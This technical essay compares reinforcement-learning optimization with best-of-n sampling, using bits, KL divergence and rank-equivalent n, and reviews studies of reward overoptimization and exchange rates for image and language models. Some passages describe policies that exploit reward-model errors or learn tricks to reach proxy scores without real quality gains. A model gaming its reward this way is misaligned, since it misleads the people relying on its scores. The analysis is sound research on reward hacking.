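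A commenter on *Optimization* notes that if we ignore time and resources, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a 2012 forum thread, a defender of the measure replies that it already accounts for time and resources implicitly. *Can you make sense of Shane Legg’s objection, then?* explains why with the example of an AI that will be destroyed in a year unless it produces something, and so gets nothing from a search that takes longer.

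That reply works for an agent with a deadline, but not for best-of-n, where we score only the final answer and don't penalize the number of samples. Each extra bit doubles the number of samples needed. In *Optimization*, Yudkowsky himself suggests separating optimization power from intelligence, which he defines as optimization power divided by the resources used. Best-of-16 gets 4 bits from 16 samples, or 0.25 bits per sample, while best-of-1,000 gets about 0.01 bits per sample. A trained policy can get the same bits from one sample, but a fair comparison must also include the resources used to train it.

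### Choosing a figure

The best measure of how much sampling a policy replaces is log₂(n), where n is the rank-equivalent best-of-n count. Since n equals the odds of winning, a policy with a win rate of 0.82 has log₂(0.82/0.18), or 2.2 bits. The result is zero for an unchanged policy and negative for one that usually loses to the base model. Applying −log₂(1 − rank) to the average rank instead gives 2.5 bits for the same policy, but gives an unchanged policy 1 bit rather than zero.

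For a single answer, the natural measure is −log₂ of the share of base samples that score at least as high. It measures how surprising such a high score would be from the base model, but one base answer in 16 reaches 4 bits by luck.

The average bits per output are most useful when rare, excellent answers matter more than occasional failures. We should report them alongside the 1.44 bits that a random draw gets. To convert an average of b bits into n, we can use the approximation

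n ≈ 0.56 × 2^b − 0.5.

The three policy answers with ranks of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.96 average 3.1 bits, which gives n = 4.3, close to the 4.6 from their mean rank. For the policy with 90% of its answers at rank 0.99 and the rest at 0.01, averaging the bits gives n = 35, compared with 8.3 from the mean rank and 69 from the median.

KL divergence in bits is the right measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved, but it is a poor way to compare different training methods.

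These figures don't measure how much information a model learned in training. Suppose adding "keep it brief" to every prompt moves a model's answers into the shortest sixteenth of what it would otherwise write. With brevity as the score, that is at least 4 bits per answer, or 4,000 bits over 1,000 prompts, from an instruction that takes about 100 bits to store as text. A model could also learn thousands of new facts and gain no bits when scored on brevity. The figures don't measure computing effort either, so two policies with the same ranks get the same bits even if one took an afternoon to train and the other took months.

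## Why KL divergence and rank give different n for the same policy

The OpenAI post converts 10 nats of reinforcement learning into an n of around 60,000 using only the KL divergence. A policy that ranked like best-of-60,000 would lose only about one pairing in 60,000 to the base model. But a policy can have a large KL divergence from the base model without its answers ranking much higher.

Hilton and Gao caution that "not all nats are equal." Best-of-n improves more per nat than reinforcement learning at small divergences, but it needs too many samples to be practical at large ones.

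### How reinforcement learning and best-of-n compared in 2022

Gao and colleagues measured the difference the same year. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. They optimized GPT-3-series language models against the proxies and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved. They ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000.

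With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores closely followed two formulas:

best-of-n: d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, α sets the early gains and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

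Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to improve the gold score, and it also reached a far higher divergence before the score began to fall. The researchers explain that best-of-n searches close to the initial model, so its divergence grows only with log n. Each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy produced by the previous step, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

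Plotting gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL divergence made reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it peaked at a higher gold score than best-of-n.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" concludes that KL divergence works well for tracking optimization within a single method but shouldn't be used to compare amounts of optimization across methods. Even within reinforcement learning, the relationship between KL divergence and score depended on the settings. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score.

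These were GPT-3-era models, trained with one reinforcement learning algorithm at mostly default settings, so the size of the difference may not be the same for current models. But the mismatch has mathematical causes that apply to any policy. More recent comparisons count base-model samples directly.

### Changes that cost KL divergence but gain no rank

Suppose a policy's answers have the same distribution of ranks as best-of-nine answers, with an average rank of 0.9. Training has also taught the policy to open every answer with a greeting that the base model uses once in 1,000 answers and that has no effect on the score. The better ranks add 1.31 nats to the KL divergence, and the greeting adds log 1,000, or 6.91 nats. The total of 8.22 nats converts to an n of about 10,000, but the rank-equivalent n is still 9.

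Any policy's KL divergence from the base model splits into two parts. The first measures how far the policy's ranks are from uniform, and the second measures how the policy's answers at each rank differ from the base model's answers at the same rank. The second part is zero for best-of-n without ties, because best-of-n selects only by score.

A trained model will usually have some KL divergence that its rank doesn't capture, because small divergences add up over the many tokens in an answer. Over a 50-token summary, 10 nats is only 0.2 nats per token, which means the tokens the policy writes are, on geometric average, about 1.2 times as likely under the policy as under the base model. Small shifts in vocabulary, tone or formatting could plausibly account for much of that.

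Gao and colleagues base their conclusion partly on the observation that some changes to a policy raise its KL divergence without raising either the proxy or the gold score. They add that a very small but well-targeted change could substantially alter a model's behavior while adding little KL divergence.

### The least KL divergence that a rank requires

A policy needs some KL divergence from the base model to rank high, though even a large divergence doesn't guarantee a high rank. We compute ranks by applying the same scoring procedure to the policy's answers and the base model's. By the data processing inequality, which Mroueh used to prove the bound for best-of-n, this can't increase the divergence between them. The policy's KL divergence is therefore at least as large as the divergence of its ranks from uniform.

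Gui and colleagues worked out the smallest divergence that can produce a given average rank. The policy that achieves it multiplies the base model's probability for an answer of rank u by an amount proportional to e^(cu), where a larger c gives a higher average rank. Its average rank and KL divergence are

average rank = e^c/(e^c − 1) − 1/c

KL = c × (average rank) − log((e^c − 1)/c).

The optimal policy reaches an average rank of 0.9 when c is about 10, with a KL divergence of 1.303 nats, the minimum for that rank. Best-of-nine reaches the same average rank with 1.308 nats, which is close to the minimum. At equal KL divergence, the win rates of best-of-n and the optimal policy differ most at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of its pairings and the optimal policy wins about 67.6%.

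The KL-equivalent n is therefore nearly a ceiling on the rank-equivalent n. For any average rank w above one half, the rank-equivalent n, w/(1 − w), exceeds the KL-equivalent n by at most about 0.1. For example, an average rank of 0.9 gives a rank-equivalent n of 9, while the least possible divergence for that rank converts to an n of 8.94. The bound also holds for averages over many prompts, because the least possible divergence is a convex function of average rank.

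KL divergence sets no corresponding lower bound on the rank-equivalent n. A policy 10 nats from the base model could have a rank-equivalent n of 60,000 or 2, or it could lose most of its comparisons with base-model samples.

The ceiling applies to every scorer because its derivation doesn't depend on what the scores mean. A policy at 1.3 nats can't have an average rank above 0.9 for helpfulness, length or anything else. The ceiling can also be used to check published figures. A win rate of 0.99 requires at least 3.6 nats, so if a paper reports 0.99 at 2 nats, either it contains an error or the win rate and KL divergence were measured against different base models.

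With ties, the KL-equivalent n is still an upper limit on the n from the odds formula, but not on the true number of tries. In the earlier two-answer example, best-of-n needed 4.1 tries to match the policy, more than the KL-equivalent n of 2.8.

### Policies with the same average rank

The two kinds of n can differ even if a policy changes only in response to the score, because policies with the same average rank can have different rank distributions. All the policies in this table have an average rank of 0.9, so their rank-equivalent n is 9.

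| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | KL-equivalent n |
|---|---|---|
| Least possible divergence | 1.303 | 8.9 |
| Best-of-nine | 1.308 | 9 |
| Resample until an answer is in the top fifth | 1.61 | 12.6 |
| Bell curve of scores, shifted upward | 1.64 | 13.0 |
| Best-of-nine with the rare greeting | 8.22 | about 10,000 |

The policy that resamples until an answer is in the top fifth is the rewind-and-repeat procedure of Beirami and colleagues, and its KL divergence is log 5. They show how to estimate the divergence without knowing what share of base answers reach the required score. For each answer, we count the number of tries M, compute 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1), or zero if M is 1, and then average over many answers.

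The shifted bell curve comes from the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, which maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the base model. The optimal policy multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by an amount proportional to e^(reward/β). If the base model's rewards follow a bell curve, this shifts the curve toward higher rewards without changing its width.

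At 10 nats, such a policy scores an average of 4.47 standard deviations above the base model, slightly better than best-of-60,000, which averages about 4.25. Yet the policy's win rate is 0.9992, which gives a rank-equivalent n of only about 1,280. When the win rate is this close to 1, the average rank depends almost entirely on how often a policy gives a mediocre answer, and this policy does so more often than best-of-60,000. Those answers barely affect the median rank, which gives an n of about 180,000, so the ceiling that KL divergence sets on n holds for the average rank but not for the median.

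In theory, then, reinforcement learning gets the highest possible average reward for its KL divergence. The models that Gao and colleagues trained needed far more divergence than best-of-n did, so a large part of their movement away from the base model probably had little to do with the reward. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that best-of-n had a better trade-off between reward and divergence than a standard reinforcement learning method when the reward was the length of a reply.

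### When a trained policy is a best-of-n policy

One choice of reward makes the two kinds of n agree exactly. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, use the logarithm of an answer's rank as the reward. With a penalty of β on KL divergence, the optimal policy multiplies the base model's probability for an answer of rank u by an amount proportional to

e^((log u)/β) = u^(1/β).

Best-of-n multiplies it by an amount proportional to u^(n−1), so the two policies are identical when

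n = 1 + 1/β.

A penalty of 0.125 gives best-of-9, and a penalty of 0.1 gives best-of-11. As the penalty grows, n approaches 1 and the policy approaches the base model. When answers can tie, the reward needs a correction of at most (log n)/(n − 1).

The formula requires the reward to be the logarithm of the rank. If the reward is the rank itself, the optimal policy has the least possible divergence for its average rank, and a penalty of 0.1 gives a rank-equivalent n of 9 instead of 11. With raw reward-model scores, the same penalty could give almost any n, because doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty.

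Sessa and colleagues point out that the logarithm discourages bad answers more than it encourages excellent ones. Moving from rank 0.01 to 0.02 raises the reward by 0.69, while moving from 0.98 to 0.99 raises it by 0.01. They conjecture that this asymmetry and the reward's independence from the scorer's scale make the policy more robust to a flawed reward model.

For long outputs, best-of-n can also come close to ordinary reinforcement learning on raw rewards. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves this in a simplified setting, where n grows exponentially with output length. At 0.2 nats per token, n would be e^10, or about 22,000, for a 50-token output. Balasundaram and Rameshwar study the same comparison for outputs in which each symbol depends on earlier ones. These results concern typical rewards and the divergence per symbol, so they are compatible with the large difference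 in average rank we found for the shifted bell curve.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Several groups have trained models to produce the output of best-of-n in a single try, a process called distillation. We know the intended n for these models in advance, though they may not reach it.

The simplest approach is to fine-tune the base model on the winning answers. Gui and colleagues found that this gave only a marginal improvement, even though it would reproduce best-of-n exactly with unlimited data. Their method also uses the losing answers. For each prompt, they drew eight answers from a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and kept the best and worst.

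They then used the fact that best-of-n raises the probability of the best answer relative to the worst by a known amount. The logarithm of that change averages

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)),

which is about 18.2 for n = 8. Training only toward this target has a loophole, because a model can lower the probability of both answers as long as it lowers the worst one more. In practice, the freed probability tended to go to very long answers. Gui and colleagues closed the loophole by combining the target with ordinary fine-tuning on the winners. The combined method had a much better win rate for a given KL divergence than the standard methods they compared it with.

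Sessa and colleagues instead minimize a mixture of the KL divergence from the policy to best-of-n and the KL divergence from best-of-n to the policy. In a summarization test with n = 8, this reduced both divergences. Runs with a fixed n eventually stopped improving, and those with a smaller n stopped sooner.

Repeating the process gets past this limit. The best of n answers, each already the best of n base samples, is the best of n² base samples. Four perfect rounds with n = 2 would give best-of-16, and sixteen rounds would give best-of-65,536, a KL divergence of about 10.1 nats. Each round needs only a few samples per prompt. Google used a version of this method to train several of its open models, including Gemma 1.1.

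Taking the best of k samples from a policy multiplies its rank-equivalent n by k only if the policy is a true best-of-n policy. For example, a policy that resamples until an answer is in the top fifth has an average rank of 0.9, which converts to an n of 9. The better of two such answers has an average rank of 0.933, which converts to 14 instead of 18.

Sessa and colleagues also compared two ways of updating the model that each round tries to improve on. In one run they replaced it every 50 training steps, and in the other they moved it a little at every step. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the average reward rose in the same way in both runs, but KL divergence was much lower with gradual updates. The KL-equivalent n would therefore have been higher for the run that replaced the model every 50 steps.

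### Ranking whole answers or single steps

The value of n also depends on what we rank. Suppose an answer has 100 independent steps, and its score is the sum of the steps' ranks, each between 0 and 1. Keeping the better of two candidates at every step raises the average score from 50 to 66.7.

Each step has a KL divergence of log 2 − ½, or 0.193 nats, so the whole answer has a divergence of 19.3 nats. Best-of-n over complete answers would need an n of about 660 million to reach the same divergence. It would need an n of about 250 million to match the average total score, because a total of 66.7 is almost six standard deviations above the base model's average.

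Matching the average rank takes far fewer tries, roughly 225,000, because the stepwise procedure occasionally has an unlucky run and loses to an unusually good base answer, about once in 225,000 pairings. The same policy is therefore equivalent to 2 tries per step, or to between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of tries per answer, depending on the measure.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes the general case. Long sequences tend to have average scores close to the overall mean, so finding an unusually good one takes a number of samples that grows exponentially with length. When selection happens at each step, the number of candidates needed doesn't depend on length. The paper acknowledges that a language model's tokens are not independent and that real rewards are rarely a simple sum over tokens. Stepwise selection also requires scoring unfinished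 answers, which can take a lot of compute.

The effect is still visible in real models, where researchers usually select blocks of tokens. Mudgal and colleagues trained a scorer to predict the final reward from an unfinished reply. When they rewarded longer replies, keeping the best of six candidates for each block gave about the same length and KL divergence as taking the best of 50 complete replies. On helpfulness and harmlessness, blockwise selection improved replies substantially but didn't match best-of-n over complete replies.

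KL divergence can imply a very large n for blockwise selection. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) uses blockwise selection for several objectives at once, with blocks of 16 tokens. Going from 2 to 16 candidates per block raised the upper bound on KL divergence from 2.9 to 27.7 nats. In best-of-n over complete answers, those bounds correspond to an n of about 47 and about 3 trillion, though the true divergences could be much lower. The paper's measure of reward, the worst result among the objectives, rose from 0.68 to 1.27.

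### What equal ranks can hide

Two policies with the same rank-equivalent n can behave very differently. Gui and colleagues compared models with win rates of around 85%, which convert to an n of about 5.7. When asked to list dirty words, the model trained with their method declined in one short sentence, while a model trained with a standard method gave a long, rambling explanation of why it wouldn't use offensive language. In some cases, standard methods with comparable win rates nearly doubled the average length of answers.

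The estimated KL divergence didn't reliably show these changes in length. Gui and colleagues note that estimating KL divergence from a limited sample is very difficult, and that policies with the same divergence can differ greatly in character.

Policies with equal ranks can also differ in true quality. Suppose the proxy score and true quality both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. The best of 1,000 answers by proxy score is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean in proxy score and 1.62 above the mean in true quality. A policy that had learned a trick for reaching the same proxy scores would also have a rank-equivalent n of 1,000, even if its true quality stayed average.

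In this example, the KL divergence is 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000 and 7.7 nats for the policy with the trick. The difference shows that the policy has changed in some way unrelated to the score, but not whether the change was harmful.

Alignment researchers have debated whether reinforcement learning causes this problem more than best-of-n does. Some argue that selection preserves the base model's link between high ratings and truth, whereas training can strengthen whatever produces high ratings without strengthening whatever produces true answers. Others reply that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, if it reaches its optimum, only reweights the base model's answers by their reward, so the mix of good and bad answers at any given reward stays the same. Training might also strengthen the sources of both high ratings and true answers, and so differ little from selection. A very large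 best-of-n is not obviously safe either. At 30 nats, n would be in the tens of trillions, and nobody has tested selection that extreme.

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the two methods are similar, at least for the models they tested. The gold scores were close at equal proxy scores, and reinforcement learning even peaked higher. But their gold standard was itself a reward model. They acknowledge that their experiments don't capture any difference between what labelers approve of and what people want, which is the difference critics worry about most.

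Large errors in a reward model can also matter more than the choice of method. Suppose the base model samples uniformly from a million ordinary sentences, with rewards spread evenly from 0 to 100, and one adversarial sentence with a mistaken reward of 100,000. If we sample until the reward exceeds 99, we get the adversarial sentence in about one of every 10,000 runs. With a KL penalty, β must be around 7,200 just to limit that sentence to half of all outputs. At that setting, an ordinary sentence with a reward of 100 is only 1.4% more likely than one with a reward of 0. Using ranks as rewards avoids the problem because the adversarial sentence's reward is then only slightly higher than that of the best ordinary sentence.

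### Rare extreme scores

The same insensitivity means that average rank can miss a large change in average score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed rewards, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. It proves that, for such rewards, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The policy only has to produce extremely high-scoring answers slightly more often than the base model does.

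For example, suppose a base model's scores exceed any value t above 1 with probability 1/t², so its average score is 2. A policy behaves like the base model 99.9% of the time and otherwise gives answers that score above 10,000, which the base model does once in 100 million samples. The policy's average score is about 22. Its average rank is 0.5005, which gives a rank-equivalent n of 1.002, and its KL divergence is about 0.01 nats, which gives a KL-equivalent n of 1.16. Both values of n are close to 1, so by either measure training appears to have changed almost nothing.

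If the extreme scores come from errors in the reward model, the answers may be no better than the base model's. Training on ranks removes the incentive to chase such scores, but it doesn't correct the reward model's ordering of answers. Kwa and colleagues also consider a policy that accepts only answers above a reward threshold, assuming that the errors are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails. As the threshold rises, the average true quality of the accepted answers falls back to the base model's level, because almost all of them score highly due to errors. A very large n under that reward model would then mean no real improvement.

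They found little sign of heavy tails in the two open reward models they examined. For one reward model, they also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for answers from a Llama chat model, but the chat model would produce it with a probability of about e^(−1,340). A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the chat model would raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

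The policy's KL divergence would be 13.35 nats, which converts to an n of about 1.7 million. But its average rank could be no higher than 0.505, which converts to an n of at most 1.02.

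## Measured exchange rates between trained models and base-model samples

Many tasks have answers that are simply right or wrong. Most comparisons between two outputs are then ties, which make the odds formula return too small an n. For these tasks we can find n from success rates instead. Suppose the base model solves a prompt with probability p and the trained model solves it with probability P. With a perfect picker, one that always recognizes a correct output, best-of-n fails only if all n tries fail, which has probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to the trained model's failure rate, 1 − P, gives

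n = ln(1 − P)/ln(1 − p).

With p = 0.1 and P = 0.8, n is 15.3, so reaching P takes 16 tries. The odds formula would give 5.7.

This n is very sensitive to p when successes are rare and to P when accuracy is nearly perfect. If p were 0.01 instead of 0.1, n would be 160. If P were 0.99 instead of 0.8, n would be 44, and no finite n matches a model that is always right.

Over many prompts, we find the exchange rate by comparing average accuracies. With a perfect picker, we can read it off the base model's pass@k curve. With any other picker, the curve is lower and may level off before it reaches the trained model's accuracy.

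### An exchange rate for image models

Bhatnagar measured the exchange rate for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an open image model, and a public version of it trained with reinforcement learning. The training reward came from GenEval, an automatic test that uses an object detector to check whether an image shows the requested objects, counts, colors and positions. Training raised the model's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95.

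The study used 398 prompts that were not in the model's training data. Of these, 258 combined objects that the reward's detector can recognize in harder ways, and 140 asked for everyday objects that it can't recognize. An image counted as correct only if it passed two automatic judges. One was a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, and the other was an object detector that was not used in training. The main practical picker was a different vision-language model, which answered a single yes/no question about whether the image matched the prompt.

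Bhatnagar specified the main test in a time-stamped plan, kept in a private repository, before generating any test images. The test compared the best of 16 images from the base model, as chosen by the practical picker, with one image from the trained model.

A single image from the trained model was correct for 68.0% of the prompts, compared with 41.2% for a single image from the base model. The table shows how much of that gap different pickers closed. PickScore and CLIPScore are older models that score how well an image fits a prompt.

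| Picker | Accuracy of best-of-16 | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 46.5% | above 32 |
| CLIPScore | 47.2% | above 32 |
| Vision-language model | 58.8% | above 32 |
| Perfect picker | 75.6% | 7.5 (5.9 to 10.0) |

In the planned test, best-of-16 scored 9.3 points lower than one image from the trained model (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). Doubling the number of base images to 32 raised best-of-n accuracy only to 60.3%. The 32 images usually included a correct one, but the picker often didn't choose it.

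A usable picker sometimes does better than this. Bhatnagar also tested a version of the model trained to draw requested text, where the reward was a program that reads the text in an image, which is also a good picker. With that program as the picker, one trained image was worth 5.6 base images, compared with 3.3 with a perfect picker.

The perfect-picker rate was similar for other models. It was 5.2 for a version of Stable Diffusion trained with a different method and 6.4 for FLUX.1-dev, another image model.

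These averages combine prompts with very different results. The perfect-picker rate was 3.9 on the 319 prompts that didn't ask for a position (such as one object left of another). On the 79 that did, even a perfect choice from 32 base images fell short of one trained image, so those prompts alone give no rate. The overall figure of 7.5 therefore depends on the mix of prompts.

The trained model did worse than best-of-16 with the practical picker on prompts that asked for set numbers of two kinds of object, such as three books and four bottles. A single image from the trained model was correct 16% of the time, compared with 35% for best-of-16. The training prompts had asked for a count of only one kind of object, which may explain the gap, though Bhatnagar did not test this.

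A high exchange rate can also come from prompts that are too easy. The rate was 6.3 on prompts with known objects but 22.4 on prompts with new ones. The new-object prompts were easier for both models, and a single image from the trained model was correct for 93% of them. The base model's curve flattens before it reaches 93%, so it needs many more samples to gain the last few points.

Sampling 16 images and choosing one takes about 16 times as much compute per prompt as drawing one trained image. The trained model would therefore save about 1,000 GPU-hours for every 134,000 prompts. The owner of the training code says training took about 2,000 GPU-hours, so the savings would equal the training compute after about 267,000 prompts.

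### How the judge changes the answer

The main result depended on which of the two automatic judges was used. Best-of-16 was 9.6 points behind the trained model under the detector alone and 2.0 points ahead under the vision-language judge alone, though the 2.0-point lead is small enough to be chance. The exchange rate with the practical picker was above 32 under the detector and 9.8 under the vision-language judge.

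Bhatnagar therefore asked people to label two images for each prompt, without telling them which model had produced each one. By their labels, best-of-16 was behind by 5.5 points. In a second check on new images, the gap was 6.5 points. On the images from the first check, the gap was 10.8 points according to the detector and almost zero according to the vision-language judge.

The detector passed 90% of the trained model's images that were labeled correct, but only 79% of the correct images that the picker had chosen from the base model. It works much like the training reward, so it probably favors the kind of images that the reward taught the model to draw. The vision-language judge passed 35% of the picker's choices that were labeled wrong, but only 19% of the trained model's wrong images. The picker's wrong choices had already fooled one vision-language model, so it isn't surprising that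 they often fooled another.

The perfect picker was perfect only by the judges' standards. When people judged its choices from eight base images, those choices scored 9.3 points below single trained images, although by the judges' count eight should have been enough to match them. In a later check, people looked through the base images themselves and stopped at the first correct one. They found one among the first eight for 79.1% of the prompts, the same as the share of single trained images they called correct. This method may favor the base model somewhat, because one person saw several images for the same prompt in a row.

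The split by position appeared in every human check. Three images from the base model were about as good as one from the trained model when the prompt didn't specify a position. For prompts that did, people found a correct image among eight base-model images only 52% of the time, while a single image from the trained model was correct 92% of the time.

### Prompts the base model almost never solves

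An average exchange rate can't show whether there are prompts the base model is unable to solve. Bhatnagar gave each model up to 128 tries at each of the 398 hard prompts. Both models solved 362 of them, only the trained model solved 20, only the base model solved 3, and neither solved 13.

The base model then got 1,024 tries at those 20 prompts and solved 10 of them. Eight of the other ten combined a position with unusual colors, such as a green laptop left of a pink pizza. People checked only the images that the judges had passed, so the base model may have solved a few more.

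The base model may still be able to draw a correct image for the ten prompts on which all 1,024 tries failed. Its true success rate on each of these prompts could be as high as 0.29%, the 95% upper limit after 1,024 failures. If the trained model solved one of them half the time, its exchange rate there would be at least 237, and the data would not give an upper limit.

### Giving both models more tries

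An exchange rate is based on only one try by the trained model. In Bhatnagar's study, when both models could sample several times and a perfect picker chose each model's best image, the trained model's lead fell from 26.8 points with one try each to 11.8 points with 32. Two trained images were worth 15.6 base images, about twice as many as one trained image was worth.

Wang and Ying found cases where the base model overtakes. They also proved a theorem that explains when this happens. Sort each model's own outputs to a prompt from worst to best, and let ΔQ(u) be the trained model's score at position u minus the base model's score at the same position, averaged over prompts. The trained model's advantage under best-of-n is then

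the integral of ΔQ(u) × n·u^(n−1) from u = 0 to 1.

The weights are the best-of-n density. With one try, every position counts equally, so the top 1% of outputs has 1% of the weight, but with 128 tries it has 72%. A trained model can have a much better average output and still do worse than the base model at large n if its best outputs are slightly worse than the base model's.

The table shows average scores on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval. The scores include partial credit, and the best sample is the one that scores highest on the same metric. FlowGRPO is a released version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that was further trained with reinforcement learning. QUPO is Wang and Ying's method, which rewards a model for its best-of-k results at several values of k instead of its average result.

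| Tries for each model | Base model | FlowGRPO | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.229 |
| 8 | 0.419 | 0.441 | 0.462 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.596 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.700 |

On GenEval2, the base model overtook FlowGRPO by the time both had 32 tries, and it overtook four other trained versions at between 8 and 64 tries. On ConceptMix, another benchmark of complex prompts, it was ahead of FlowGRPO by the time both had eight tries, at 0.674 to 0.670. QUPO kept a small lead over the base model through 128 tries on both benchmarks.

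When the models had to draw text, training gave a lead that shrank with more tries but stayed positive. The lead hardly changed with more tries when the score predicted human preferences.

Interpolating from the table also gives an exchange rate of roughly 2, since one FlowGRPO image scores 0.235 and best-of-4 from the base model scores 0.337. The rate depends on the test as much as on the model. Bhatnagar's 7.5 appears to be for the same released model, but the two studies used different prompts, and Bhatnagar gave no credit for partly correct images.

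### Language models

For language models, the comparison began with a 2025 paper by Yang Yue and colleagues, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They studied models trained with rewards based on checks a program can make, such as whether a math answer is correct. On math, coding and visual reasoning problems, the trained models did better with one try, but the base models solved more problems when both had many tries. They took this as a sign that training often narrows the range of problems a model can solve.

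Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *The Best of N Worlds*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on programming-contest problems, rewarding it for the share of tests its programs passed. Its success rate rose from 21.1% to 25.7% with one try but fell from 54.1% to 51.6% with 128 tries. The exchange rate is therefore below 128, though these figures don't give it more exactly.

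*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed tables. It compares a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with ProRL, a version of that model trained with unusually long reinforcement learning. The tasks below are from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically checked puzzles. The paper reports success rates at sample counts that are powers of two, so we can place each exchange rate between two of those counts.

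| Task | Base, one try | ProRL, one try | Exchange rate | Success with the most tries tested, base and ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| power_function | 47% | 62% | 2 to 4 | 100% and 90% |
| arc_1d | 1% | 4% | 2 to 4 | 57% and 68% |
| boxnet | 2% | 10% | 8 to 16 | 35% and 49% |
| family_relationships | 14% | 84% | 32 to 64 | 100% and 88% |
| dice | 0% | 18% | 32 to 64 | 100% and 100% |
| Hard graph coloring | 12% | 96% | 512 to 1,024 | 100% and 100% |
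| Graph coloring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88% | 2,048 to 4,096 | 90% and 100% |

Exchange rates for a single trained model vary by a factor of about a thousand, and they are only weakly related to whether the base model eventually catches up. The base model can solve every hard graph coloring problem, even though one ProRL answer on that task is worth at least 512 base answers. On arc_1d, one ProRL answer is worth at most four base answers, but ProRL is still ahead after each model has had 2,048 tries.

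On boxnet, the exchange rate grows with the number of ProRL answers. One ProRL answer matches 8 to 16 base-model answers, while 16 ProRL answers match 512 to 1,024. A thousand ProRL answers solve more problems than 16,384 base-model answers.

Some of the gain may come from answer format. ProRL had trained on Reasoning Gym puzzles, and the base model often gave answers in a form that the checker rejected. Wu and colleagues rewrote the instructions and cleaned up the answers before scoring them, which should have removed much of this effect but perhaps not all.

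They also counted the individual questions each model solved across a wider set of benchmarks, with up to 8,192 tries at each math question and 1,024 or 2,048 at most of the others. A later version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but it never solved 175 that the base model did. Larger models kept nearly all of the base model's successes, but in every comparison they lost more questions than they gained.

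Chance affects these counts. If a model solves a question once in 8,192 tries on average, a run of 8,192 tries will miss it 37% of the time. But chance should affect both models about equally, so it can't easily explain why losses outnumber gains by more than three to one.

Lucky guesses are a more serious problem. Answers in the AIME, a math competition used in several of these benchmarks, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniformly random guessing would almost certainly hit the correct answer within 8,192 tries. A base model that needs thousands of attempts to match the trained model may have guessed some answers without solving the problems, and counting lucky guesses makes the exchange rate too low.

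### How the rate changes with the number of tries

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, looked for a general rule connecting the two models' tries. They used pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, with 1 to 16 tries each, and fitted

base tries ≈ α × (trained tries)^β.

Here α is roughly the number of base answers that one trained answer is worth. If β is 1, each further trained answer is worth as many base answers as the first. A β of 1 fit best for GPQA, a set of science questions, and for IFEval, a test of following instructions. For a set of 500 math problems, β was about 0.6, so matching twice as many trained answers took only about 1.5 times as many base answers. With 16 trained answers, each was worth about a third as many base answers as a single trained answer on its own.

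On the four benchmarks used to fit the rule, it predicted the trained 7-billion-parameter model's success rate to within 3.4 percentage points on average. It did nearly as well on several other models. The base model could also use a different sampling method, so the rule doesn't isolate the effect of the number of tries. The rule was less accurate beyond 16 tries. On AIME problems, with up to 256 tries, the average error was 12.5 points.

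Sun and colleagues compared the two models on the 500 math problems under 24 sampling settings, using the same sampling method for both. With up to four tries, the base model matched the trained one in none of the settings. It did so in 2 settings with eight tries and in 13 with 16 tries.

### Why more correct answers can mean fewer solved problems

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, any gain in average accuracy must lower the success rate on some prompt. The proof assumes that a language model chooses among several strategies for solving problems, and that training changes only how often it chooses each one. The main condition is that each strategy can solve some prompts that no other strategy can. Using one strategy more means using another less, which lowers the success rate on the prompts that only the other strategy can solve.

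For example, suppose strategy A always solves 70% of the prompts, strategy B always solves the other 30%, and neither works on the other's prompts. The base model uses each strategy half the time and gets 50% right. Training makes it use A 90% of the time, which raises its accuracy to 66%. With two tries per prompt, both models solve 75% of the prompts. With four, the base model solves 94% and the trained model solves 80%.

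In this example, the exchange rate is 3.3 on A's prompts and 0.15 on B's, where the trained model has become much worse. The pooled rate is about 1.6, which looks like a small improvement everywhere.

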